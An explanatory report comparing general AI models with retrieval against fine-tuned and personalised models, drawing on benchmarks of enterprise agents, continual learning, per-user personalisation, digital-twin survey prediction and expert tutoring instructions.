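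Coding agents compete on more equal terms, since the user gives each of them the same code to work on. In March 2026 the code editor company Cursor released Composer 2, built from Kimi K2.5, a downloadable general model, by continued pretraining and then reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In Cursor's published results, Composer 2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 but lower than GPT-5.4 on a public test of command-line work. Composer 2's more obvious advantage was its price of $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The *Peer Review File* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25.

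### Cheaper and faster without being more accurate

A specialised model that only matches a general one may still be worth building. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the smallest MedGemma model cost about 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. Larger models often scored higher, but MedGemma did well for its size, especially with medical images. A small model can also run on a hospital's own computers, so patients' records can stay there.

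Speed also matters in patient care. According to Healthtech Analytics, OpenEvidence's standard model, Osler, answers in under five seconds, while its most thorough one, Snow, takes about five minutes. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for quick lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

Specialised products can cost the customer more than general ones. OpenEvidence is free to American clinicians because advertisers pay for it, but an individual subscription that includes UpToDate Expert AI costs about $699 a year. At February 2026 prices, a question to GPT-5.2 with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output cost about 1.6 cents, so $699 would buy roughly 44,000 questions. Web searches and hidden reasoning would add to the cost, perhaps several times over, but few doctors ask even a tenth that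 many questions a year.

A specialist model's cost advantage can also disappear before the savings cover its training. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* estimates that a hospital that pretrained its own small model from scratch would recover the expense after using it on about 40 billion tokens. At 50,000 notes a day and 1,000 tokens per note, that would take 800 days. If a cheaper general model were released in the meantime, the hospital would break even later or not at all.

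## Can a general model find local knowledge in a company's records?

A company that doesn't want to train a model can connect a general one to its records. This is contestant b in the four-way comparison, the general model with access. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), this approach, called retrieval, is now the default when companies want answers about documents that the model's maker never trained on. Its success depends on whether the software finds the right records and whether the model can work out what they imply.

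### Retrieval step by step

The technical name for retrieval is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, built a typical system. It has five steps, and each can fail:

1. Software splits the documents into passages of 1,000 tokens. Neighbouring passages share 300 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. But a long email thread can still end up with a question in one passage and its answer in another.
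2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and the software stores it in an index. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. An important passage may not resemble any question that people ask about it.
3. The embedding model also turns the user's question into a vector, q. The software finds the 20 passages whose vectors, p, have the highest cosine similarity, q·p / (|q||p|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. A slower model compares each of the 20 with the question and keeps the best four. If the answer needs five passages, at least one will be missing.
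4. The software puts the four passages into the general model's input, ahead of the question. Space is limited, so an irrelevant passage can crowd out a useful one.
5. The model answers. It may overlook or misread a passage, especially in a long input, and if the search found the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it.

*Generation-Augmented Generation* describes retrieval as particularly difficult with private and fast-changing information. Retrieval is also less reliable when an answer needs several passages. If a search finds any given passage 90% of the time and an answer needs three, the search will find all three only about 73% of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

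Hidden facts are even harder to find. If someone asks such a system who chooses the dairy's suppliers, the passages most similar to the question will be contracts and emails that the purchasing director signed. The evidence for the plant manager's influence might be 30 exchanges in which he questioned an order and a smaller order followed. None of them mentions choosing suppliers, and even if the system retrieved four of them, that would be too few to show the pattern.

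### Looking facts up or training them in

Yang and colleagues also compared retrieval with fine-tuning as ways to give a model new facts. They used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to produce more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024. Each question required combining several pieces of information. They tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters, all trained before those events. Guessing would score 25%.

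| What the models had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 28–33% |
| Further training on the raw text | 32–39% |
| Retrieval from the text | 65–75% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the events | 81–88% |

The models learned surprisingly little from training on raw text. This may be partly because the experiment cut training sequences off at 300 tokens, while the passages were 1,000 tokens long. If that limit applied to the raw text, the models weren't trained on most of it.

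Fine-tuning on questions and answers did best, but the comparison favoured it. DeepSeek generated the training questions and GPT-4 generated the test questions, both from the same passages, so some test questions were probably close to training questions. A company could copy this method by using a model to generate training questions about its files. It would work best for questions that the company could predict.

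Retrieval hardly helped in the medical comparison described earlier, which also used small models. The results probably differ because the medical models had already learned much of the textbook material, whereas the events of 2024 could not have been in these models' training data. A company's local facts are more like the events of 2024. But Yang and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned model that could also use retrieval, so their results don't measure the gap between b and c. The models were also several years behind the frontier.

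Retrieval has another advantage if the dairy asks its supplier to delete information about the plant manager. The supplier can delete a document, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a learned pattern from a model's weights.

### Agents that query systems and run code

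An agent can make repeated tool calls, reading each result and deciding what to do next, until it has an answer. For example, it could list every order that the plant manager questioned and then fetch the invoice that followed each one. If it can also run code, it can use a script to process thousands of records and return only the totals, so the model doesn't have to read every record.

Testing such agents on real companies is difficult because the data is confidential and nobody has a list of correct answers. Eon, a company that generates fictional businesses for developers to test agents on, built a benchmark to get around this. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program creates a business's staff and customers, then the deals, support tickets and recorded calls that connect them. Simulated versions of real products, such as Salesforce for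 sales records, Zendesk for support and Gong for calls, each show part of the same data. Code computes the correct answers from that data, so nobody has to judge the agents' answers.

In the first experiment, nine models each made three attempts at 33 questions about a financial technology firm with 40 customers. The models had to discover which of about 290 tools they needed. GPT-5.4 mini was right 42.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 76.8%. On average, the models scored 92.6% on questions that only required selecting records by a condition, but 3.7% on questions in which each lookup depended on the one before. None ever found the median time to resolve a support ticket.

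These agents couldn't run code. They had at most 40 tool calls per question and could see only 8,000 characters of each result, so they were reading through text to do tasks that a spreadsheet does instantly. The models also failed in different ways. In 99 attempts, Opus 4.8 never gave a wrong answer. When it failed, it either said wrongly that the information wasn't there or stopped without answering. GPT-5.4 mini gave 41 wrong answers, which would be more dangerous in a real company because somebody might act on them.

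Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, tested newer models in September 2026 on a larger invented firm, with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. They began with 27 questions for which every rule was stated in either the question or a company document. One asked what percentage of customers in each size class had an urgent ticket still open. The four strongest models got between 22 and 25 right when they could run code. Running code raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 8 to 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 1 to 22.

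A general model needs little more than access to the records to answer questions like these. An employee whose advantage is knowing how to assemble the quarterly figures from three systems has probably already lost that advantage.

### The service credit that no contract shows

Gruenbaum and colleagues then added eight questions that depended on hidden facts. In each case, the most obvious record pointed to the wrong answer.

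One question was what service credit the customer Dovewood Analytics was owed on its contract. A service credit is a discount a supplier gives when its service falls short. The contract, which ran from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024, showed a credit of 0.

However, on a recorded call in August 2024, the salesperson had promised five percentage points off for every calendar month of the contract in which Dovewood had to open an urgent ticket. The discount was capped at 15 points and applied from the first such month. She said it wasn't in the paperwork yet.

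To answer correctly, an agent had to find the call and apply the rule to the support records. Dovewood had opened 11 tickets, four of them urgent, in December 2023 and in March, May and September 2024. Four months at five percentage points each make 20, which the cap reduces to 15. The credit covers ten months, from December 2023 through September 2024. The agent had to get the percentage, the starting month and the number of months right.

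An agent that missed the September ticket would still have reached 15, since three months are enough. The question therefore tests finding the promise more than finding every ticket. Dovewood had only 23 recorded calls, so an agent that checked for promises missing from the contract could find this one without much work.

### Results on the hidden facts

Each of the six models ran in two agent programs, one of which could run code. That made 12 agents. They tried all eight questions three times, for 24 runs each.

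| Model | Stated rules, no code (of 27) | Stated rules, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, no code (of 24) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not run | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet 5 matched Fable 5.1 when the rules were stated, but got fewer than half as many right when they weren't. Code, which had helped a lot earlier, didn't help with hidden facts, because somebody still has to know which records to trust, however quickly a script can read them all.

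With only 24 runs per agent, most of the differences between neighbouring agents could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is too large for that. Both are OpenAI models and had the same records and tools, so the records can't be why the earlier model did worse.

The questions also varied greatly in difficulty:

| Question | What the agent had to notice | Correct runs (of 36) |
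|---|---|---|
| Which contact has left the customer's company? | A remark on a call | 21 |
| Why did a customer drop an additional purchase? | A remark on a call that blamed an outage | 13 |
| How much business is one salesperson expected to close? | The method behind an old report | 12 |
| Which planned feature was a lost deal waiting for? | A remark on a call | 10 |
| What service credit is the customer owed? | A promise on a call | 10 |
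| Which of two sales systems has the right amount for a deal? | A field that names the system to rely on | 7 |
| Which renewal offer did the customer sign? | Only one offer was still valid on the signing date | 1 |
| Which engineer has the most planned work open? | One of two projects had stopped changing | 0 |

On the four questions where somebody had stated the hidden rule on a call, the best agents usually found it, and Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all 12 of its runs without code. The old report listed a salesperson's deals with a committed amount for each, but not the rules for calculating those amounts. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and applied them to current data in every run, while no other model did so in any run. A general model can therefore sometimes recover a method that nobody wrote down, as long as its results are on file.

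### Where the agents failed

The two hardest questions required choosing among similar records, with only dates to show which one the company relied on. All the agents together answered them correctly once in 72 runs. (The paper's abstract says 84, but 12 agents with three runs on each of two questions make 72.)

The strongest agents didn't seem to detect that these questions were difficult. Those built on Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 7 to 17 tool calls on them, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six, and never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents read the record named in the question, found a plausible value and stopped.

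Those four agents were wrong in all 12 of their runs on the question about the signed offer. The customer had received three offers, so 12 random guesses would all be wrong less than 1% of the time. The agents probably shared a mistake, such as choosing the most recent offer. The official answer may also be less obvious than the question's designers believed. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because the saved results don't include the agents' wrong answers and nobody gave the questions to people.

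A new employee who was unsure which offer the customer had signed would ask a colleague, but these agents had nobody to ask. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents get hidden facts by asking, using 423 business cases in which the agent had to question a simulated interviewer. Agents that did well on ordinary business questions didn't reliably do well in the interviews. With GPT-4.1, the set-up that scored highest on the interviews scored lowest on easy and medium questions about business knowledge. Most of the detailed results are for older models, so they are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 ask questions.

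The Eon experiment has other limits. Eon's staff designed both the benchmark and the data, and the company has an interest in showing that agents need testing. All the hidden-fact results come from one invented firm. The program added each remark to the end of a call about something else, and the salesperson's promise is as precise as a contract clause. A real salesperson might have said only that she would make it up to them, and then no search could have found the 15% figure.

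Every hidden fact in the benchmark left evidence in the records, so the experiment measures how well an agent can infer local knowledge from files. It doesn't test knowledge that nobody recorded. The best score of 18 out of 24 therefore doesn't mean that a general model could learn three quarters of what an experienced employee knows.

Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing facts as the kind an employee learns in the first weeks, such as which system has the right amounts. In Collins's terms this is relational tacit knowledge, which people could explain if anyone asked. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written list of such facts and measuring how much of the gap it closes, but they haven't yet done so. If a page of notes closed most of the gap, these facts would not give experienced staff a lasting advantage, though somebody would still have to write the page and keep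 it up to date.

### Do models need to learn on the job?

An employee who discovers that the sales system is wrong about service credits will remember it next time, but a general model starts each task without that information unless software supplies it again.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called this lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent more than 100 hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast, but still hired people because they improved. His editors noticed for themselves what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up his taste halfway through a session, but lost it when the session ended.

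Patel compared written instructions to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, writing down what went wrong, and giving the notes to the next student, who has never played. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

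Patel's other example is weaker evidence for his view. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Unlike saxophone playing, that reason was easy to put into words, and a better summary would have included it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a February interview with Patel (2026) that a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can take the code as input and start work. He compared reading a million tokens to days or weeks of human learning, and thought that this and broad training might together be enough for most purposes. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of past work.

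The account manager's job is somewhere in between. If she and the dairy have exchanged 3,000 emails of 300 tokens each, the whole correspondence is 900,000 tokens. A model that accepts a million tokens could read all of it before every decision, without relying on a search that might miss a passage. It would still lack anything the plant manager said at lunch that nobody wrote down.

The two men also disagreed about timing. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Amodei guessed that an AI video editor as good as a person with six months' experience was one to three years away. He sells such models, so he has an interest in giving a short forecast.

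In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel accepts that models learn quickly from their input but doubts that the input can keep growing. He calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token it reads. If a week of work takes a million tokens, six months would take 26 million tokens and about 8 terabytes of memory. Newer designs can compress this memory, and Amodei regards long inputs as an engineering problem.

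Patel also thinks perfect recall is the wrong goal. People get better at a job by turning experience into general intuitions, and he believes models will have to do the same in their weights. The opposite view is that models can learn to take better notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training them to write notes that help with later tasks, with a penalty for length, but reports no experiments.

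### Tests of learning from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on notes and long inputs. It tested AI systems on sequences of related problems in six fields, including sales forecasting, software and poker. In one sequence, an agent answered 40 questions about a database with obscure names and inconsistent price formats. It could make up to 15 queries per question and scored higher for using fewer, so it benefited from remembering what it had learned. Halfway through, a change to the database made some of that knowledge wrong.

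Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with and without its earlier experience and calculated its normalised gain:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, an agent that saves 20% of its queries without experience and 40% with it has a gain of (40 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 25%. The best system in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input, averaged 25.4% across the six fields.

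| System | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Sonnet 4.6, own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 (searches saved memories) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE (keeps a playbook of lessons) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Both models gained less from their own notes than from their full history, which supports Patel's doubts about notes. The results also support Amodei's point that a long input can achieve much of what learning would. A more capable model doesn't necessarily learn better, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 19.5% from its full history.

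It is hard to judge whether a gain of 25% is low, because the maximum may be out of anyone's reach and the test had no human participants. The averages also hide large differences between fields. Sonnet 4.6 clearly learned from experience in sales forecasting, but hardly at all in poker, software or the analysis of disease studies. In software, the model may have failed to learn, or it may have been able to get what it needed by rereading the code, as Amodei would expect.

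Experience sometimes made the systems worse. Asawa and colleagues found that they kept repeating early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. This is a serious weakness because local knowledge changes so often. If the dairy reorganised its purchasing, an agent with nine years of notes might do worse than a new one.

The models in this test came out between December 2025 and April 2026, but the problem remained in October. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 11 frontier models and variants on long sequences of office work and still described continual learning as a key challenge for agents. It kept the models' weights fixed, as Asawa and colleagues had, so neither test can show whether updating the weights, the approach Patel favours, would work better.

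### Learning in the weights

Patel describes a method called on-policy self-distillation. After a week's work, a model with a record of the whole week in its input acts as the teacher. The same model without that record attempts real tasks, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. It learns to act as if it remembered the week, without having to memorise everything that happened. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in a model's weights may be closer than people assume.

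Local knowledge is hard to train into a model because changing the weights usually takes a lot of data. Patel's example of a product that already learns from use is Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers and learns which ones they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and they all train it to do the same thing. Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users. An account manager might make 200 decisions a year about the dairy, and only some of them would contain anything new for a model to learn.

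Start-ups are working on models that can find local knowledge in a company's records. The founders of one, Engram, say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that a poor understanding of new and changing situations now limits models more than a lack of intelligence does. They have a commercial interest in this view, because they are building models that never stop training.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's 2025 essay, agreed that models learn less than people from each example and are worse at judging their own work. But he thought both weaknesses were matters of degree and already shrinking. He suspected that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product.

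## Do personalised models outperform a general model that has the user's history?

Patel knew of no product that learned different things in its weights for different users, but researchers have built such systems. Their experiments apply the comparison between contestants b and c to a single person. They compare a model that is given the person's history with one that is trained on it, to test whether the training adds anything.

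### Two ways to draft an email in someone's style

Suppose the account manager wants an assistant to write in her style when it answers the dairy's complaint about a late delivery. In the first method, software finds a few of her replies to similar complaints and puts them into a general model's input. It can also add preferences she has stated, such as never apologising twice. The model's weights stay the same, so this works as soon as she has written a few emails, and she can change a preference by editing a line of text.

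More examples of an author's writing don't always help a model imitate it. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best imitations with five. Some styles are also harder to imitate than others. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), models given a few samples partly imitated ordinary people's emails and news articles, but struggled with their blogs and forum posts.

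The second method trains a small set of extra weights for her. Each training example pairs a message she received with the reply she sent. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each large weight matrix W in the general model alone and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A could have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so training would set only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Once trained, the assistant answers faster because it doesn't have to process old emails. But a new user has no history to train it on, and it needs more training when a user's preferences change.

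A third method combines the two. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, trained a network on many users' texts to produce B and A directly from a new user's examples. A phone can run this network, although it lacks the memory to train a model. The method did at least as well as the other two. Augenstein and colleagues note that putting examples in the input works well with large models but less well than training in models with 2 to 10 billion parameters. Most published comparisons use small models, so they probably favour training.

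### The LaMP tests

*LaMP*, by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, is the standard benchmark. It has three classification tasks, such as tagging a film as a particular user would, and four writing tasks, such as writing a headline in a journalist's style.

In 2024 tests on the LaMP benchmark with an 11-billion-parameter model, retrieval from the user's history improved on the unpersonalised model by about 15% on average, compared with about 1% for training per-user weights and 16% for both together. Users with more documents tended to gain more from training, so the small average gain was probably due in part to a shortage of data per user.

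Two years later, *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite result on six of the tasks, most of which had about 100 test users.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | Private weights | Mostly shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (% correct) | 47.0 | 55.2 | 61.9 | 64.5 |
| News categories (% correct) | 78.3 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
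| Product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines (word overlap, out of 100) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 22.2 |
| Titles of academic papers (word overlap) | 47.7 | 50.4 | 53.5 | 56.4 |
| Rewritten tweets (word overlap) | 52.0 | 56.1 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

Private weights beat retrieval on five tasks, though only slightly on tweets. One likely reason for the reversal is that all four systems in the table were first trained on other people's examples of the task, which the 2024 tests excluded to protect privacy. This training made a large difference on film tags, where the original model got only 3.2% right. After a model has been trained on the task, a user's own examples only have to teach it how she differs from other people.

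Sui and colleagues then tested how much of a user's private set of weights is specific to that user. They found 32 directions of change, out of about 4,096, that were common in one group of users. These captured 54% to 68% of the changes that training had made to other users' weights, compared with less than 1% for 32 random directions.

The last column shows the system built on this finding. For each request, it picks four of 32 shared corrections based on the user's history and the question. It fits only eight numbers to each user, compared with 4.19 million in the private weights. Removing those eight numbers and the machinery that applies them lowers the film score only from 64.5% to 63.4%. With a single record of the user's past choices, the system still categorised 80.6% of news articles correctly.

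The training therefore mostly teaches the model how people differ, and the user's history shows which differences apply to her. This favours a company with many users over one that trains each person's model on that person's data alone, as Workshop Labs planned to do. But LaMP tests tastes and style, and a bank of shared corrections could not contain a fact that only one person knows. The base model, Llama-2-7B, is also from 2023, and a frontier model might make much better use of the retrieved records.

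### Who gains from training

In *Fast and Accurate*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of training on a user's history depended on how similar the items in it were. For users with varied histories, retrieval alone did better than training or the two combined. For users whose histories kept to a few subjects, training did about as well as retrieval. Training also gave faster answers, since adding four retrieved texts more than doubled the wait. Yang and colleagues' own system trains on the core of each history and uses retrieval for the rest.

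The most impressive result from training a model on one person's writing comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). AI models and graduates of creative writing programmes wrote passages in a published author's style, and readers chose between them without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, general readers rated them about equal to the graduates on style. Once the models were fine-tuned on the author's complete works, general readers had an estimated 80% chance of preferring the AI's style, and readers with writing degrees had an estimated 74% chance.

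However, the fine-tuned models were trained on every book, while the others were given only a few excerpts, so part of the gain may come from having more of the author's text. A fairer test would put the books into the general model's input. The account manager could run a test like this herself, because her half of the emails with the dairy is about as long as three or four novels, which is plenty for training but still fits into a general model's input.

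### When preferences change

Newer benchmarks test whether a model can keep up with a person over time. For *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 artificial users from more than a million anonymised actions on Meta's social media, then added AI-written chats, messages and calendars. Each history came to about 400,000 tokens. Jiang and colleagues compared ways of giving a general model the history, but didn't test per-user weights.

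GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% overall with the full history, 49.4% with short notes that it kept updating, and 48.8% with a memory store that it searched. The notes used about 5,300 tokens per question, compared with 417,000 for the full history. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with notes than with the full history (51.5% against 47.7%). The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 searching through the files, scored only 53.7%.

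Notes worked particularly well for preferences that had expired, such as an interest in a city after the trip was over. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% on these questions with notes, 73% with the full history and 57% with the searchable store. With the store, it used an outdated preference about half the time. This differs from Asawa and colleagues' finding that models gained more from full histories than from their own notes. Rewriting notes loses details, but it also lets the model remove what is no longer true. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a case in which the model crossed out a woman's old liking for spicy food and pork when it wrote a summary, while retrieval failed to find some of the stored preferences.

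In *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 42 people logged their meals, work, shopping and moods for 28 to 44 days. Each also answered 100 four-option questions about their preferences, and 54 models tried to predict the answers. On average, the models predicted 34.8% of answers correctly with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 73.2%, but the input for that test included a vague summary of the person's survey answers. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. AI had written about half of the events in the log, some of them to hint at the answers, and removing these cut the scores of four models by 2 to 11 points.

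The choice of general model still mattered a great deal. With the fullest input, GPT-5 scored 58.5%, GPT-5.4 62.6% and GPT-6 Astra 73.2%. Newer models weren't always better, as Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.5. But a user who kept the same records would usually have got better predictions by switching to a newer model, without any personalised training.

### Predicting what someone will say

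Zhang and colleagues never asked their participants the same questions twice, so nobody knows how close to perfect a prediction could get. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey, and filled them in again two weeks later. A November 2026 revision of the paper tests recent models on questions withheld from their input.

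| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with interview and surveys | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned, with interview and surveys | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned, with demographics only | 62.2% |
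| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Access to what a person had said raised Opus's score by 12.4 points. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen, a smaller downloadable model, by 6.2 points, but this put it only 2.4 points ahead of Opus, which was not fine-tuned. The fine-tuning used other participants' answers to the same questions, so it produced one set of weights for everyone. It barely helped without the individual's own interview and surveys.

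The first version of this study became known for a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If someone repeats 80% of her answers when asked again, a simulation that matches 68% of her answers scores 85%. In the revised results, Opus with the interview and surveys would score 92% on this scale, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

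A model can predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat those answers themselves. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

The interviews did not help predict how participants would behave in games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus's average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played a second time. Perhaps people can't describe what drives such choices, which would make that knowledge tacit. But the models' choices were also more calculating and self-interested than people's, so the errors may be due to the models rather than to anything missing from the interviews.

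Other researchers have found such simulations, often called digital twins, weaker than the 85% suggests. In one part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people's answers correlated at 0.46 with their twins' answers. The twins' answers also varied too little. On one question, 99.8% of twins gave the recommended answer, compared with 71.5% of people. Twins matched people better on questions about the people themselves than on questions about their employers, probably because the twins were built from data about individuals. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) concludes that twins can recover a person's broad profile but imitate human judgment poorly.

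Park and colleagues' revision confirms much of this criticism for simulations that use only demographics. Adding interviews and surveys roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured, such as answers that vary too little between people. The eighth, excessive rationality, didn't decrease.

### Taking the history elsewhere

Since most of the gain comes from the user's history, an assistant's lead over its rivals depends largely on whether the user can move that history to another assistant. Moving it became much easier in 2026. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced in March that Gemini could import a user's key preferences and relationships from other AI apps. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download a full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it to Gemini. The import tools were not available at launch in the European Economic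 Area, Switzerland or the UK, according to Times of AI's *Google Gemini Can Now Import Your ChatGPT and Claude Chats*.

Claude's import tool moves a summary. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* explains that the user asks the old assistant to write down what it remembers and pastes the result into Claude. Despite the headline, this will lose some information. The loss hardly matters for general opinions. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. It matters much more for finding something specific. When users in PersonaMem-v3 vaguely recalled an old post, GPT-5.5 scored 48.8% at finding it when given the full history and 6.2% when given notes.

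Weights trained for one user, like those trained for a firm, generally don't work in a competing provider's model, so a user who switches would have to take the texts they were trained on and train new weights.

Chats are also only part of the data companies have about people. In the social media data behind PersonaMem-v3, about 95% of the signals were implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. An exported chat history leaves these signals out, so a platform that records what people do keeps an advantage over one that has only their chats. The account manager has a similar problem if she changes jobs, because the emails that show an assistant how she writes to clients stay with her old employer.

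## Can AI learn skills that experts cannot explain?

The account manager's emails show what she wrote to her clients, but not how she decided what to write. Even if she can't explain that, her employer can try to pass on her skill by using a model to turn her past decisions into instructions for other people, or by training a model to make the decisions itself.

### Instructions inferred from tutors' replies

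In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Mina Cho and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested the use of instructions on 700 excerpts from maths tutoring conversations with American children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ended with a child's mistake and an inexperienced tutor's reply. Researchers on an earlier project had asked expert tutors how they would have replied, and interviewed four experts about how they decide what to say.

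The interviews produced three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step came with a list of options, such as giving a hint or motivating the student.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the excerpts, with both the novice's and the expert's replies, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to extract the experts' thinking process, and it produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write one set of steps without seeing any excerpts, and another set from the excerpts with exactly three steps, to match the experts' format.

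The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored maths and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups received a set of steps and the fifth received none. Each person replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's for the same mistake.

| Guidance for the novices | Novices | Gap to the experts (points) |
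|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing excerpts | 85 | 0.48 |
| Exactly three steps inferred from the excerpts | 94 | 0.46 |
| Steps the experts stated in interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| Steps inferred from the excerpts, in any format | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices who used the eight inferred steps scored 0.52 points closer to the experts than novices who used the experts' own steps. They did about as well as the experts, although the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two groups runs from −0.78 to 0.61. The steps that GPT-4o wrote without any excerpts worked about as well as the experts' steps, so a general model could already produce guidance on replying to mistakes that was roughly as useful as the guidance from the interviews.

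The inferred steps also helped when GPT-4o wrote the replies. On 122 mistakes it had not seen before, its replies scored 0.25 points higher with the inferred steps than with the experts' steps, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. These scores also counted how human the replies sounded.

### What the experts had left out

Most of the novices' improvement was in tone. Compared with the experts' steps, the inferred steps narrowed the gap in caring by 0.82 points but made no significant difference to usefulness. The second inferred step is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and the last is to end with encouragement. In the experts' version, encouraging the student is one option in a long list. About 60% of the replies from novices with the inferred steps opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try".

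This is useful for training tutors, but it is weak evidence that AI can learn what experts can't put into words, because an expert tutor could easily say that she praises effort. The habit got too little prominence in the interviews, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to emphasize or because the format made it hard to notice.

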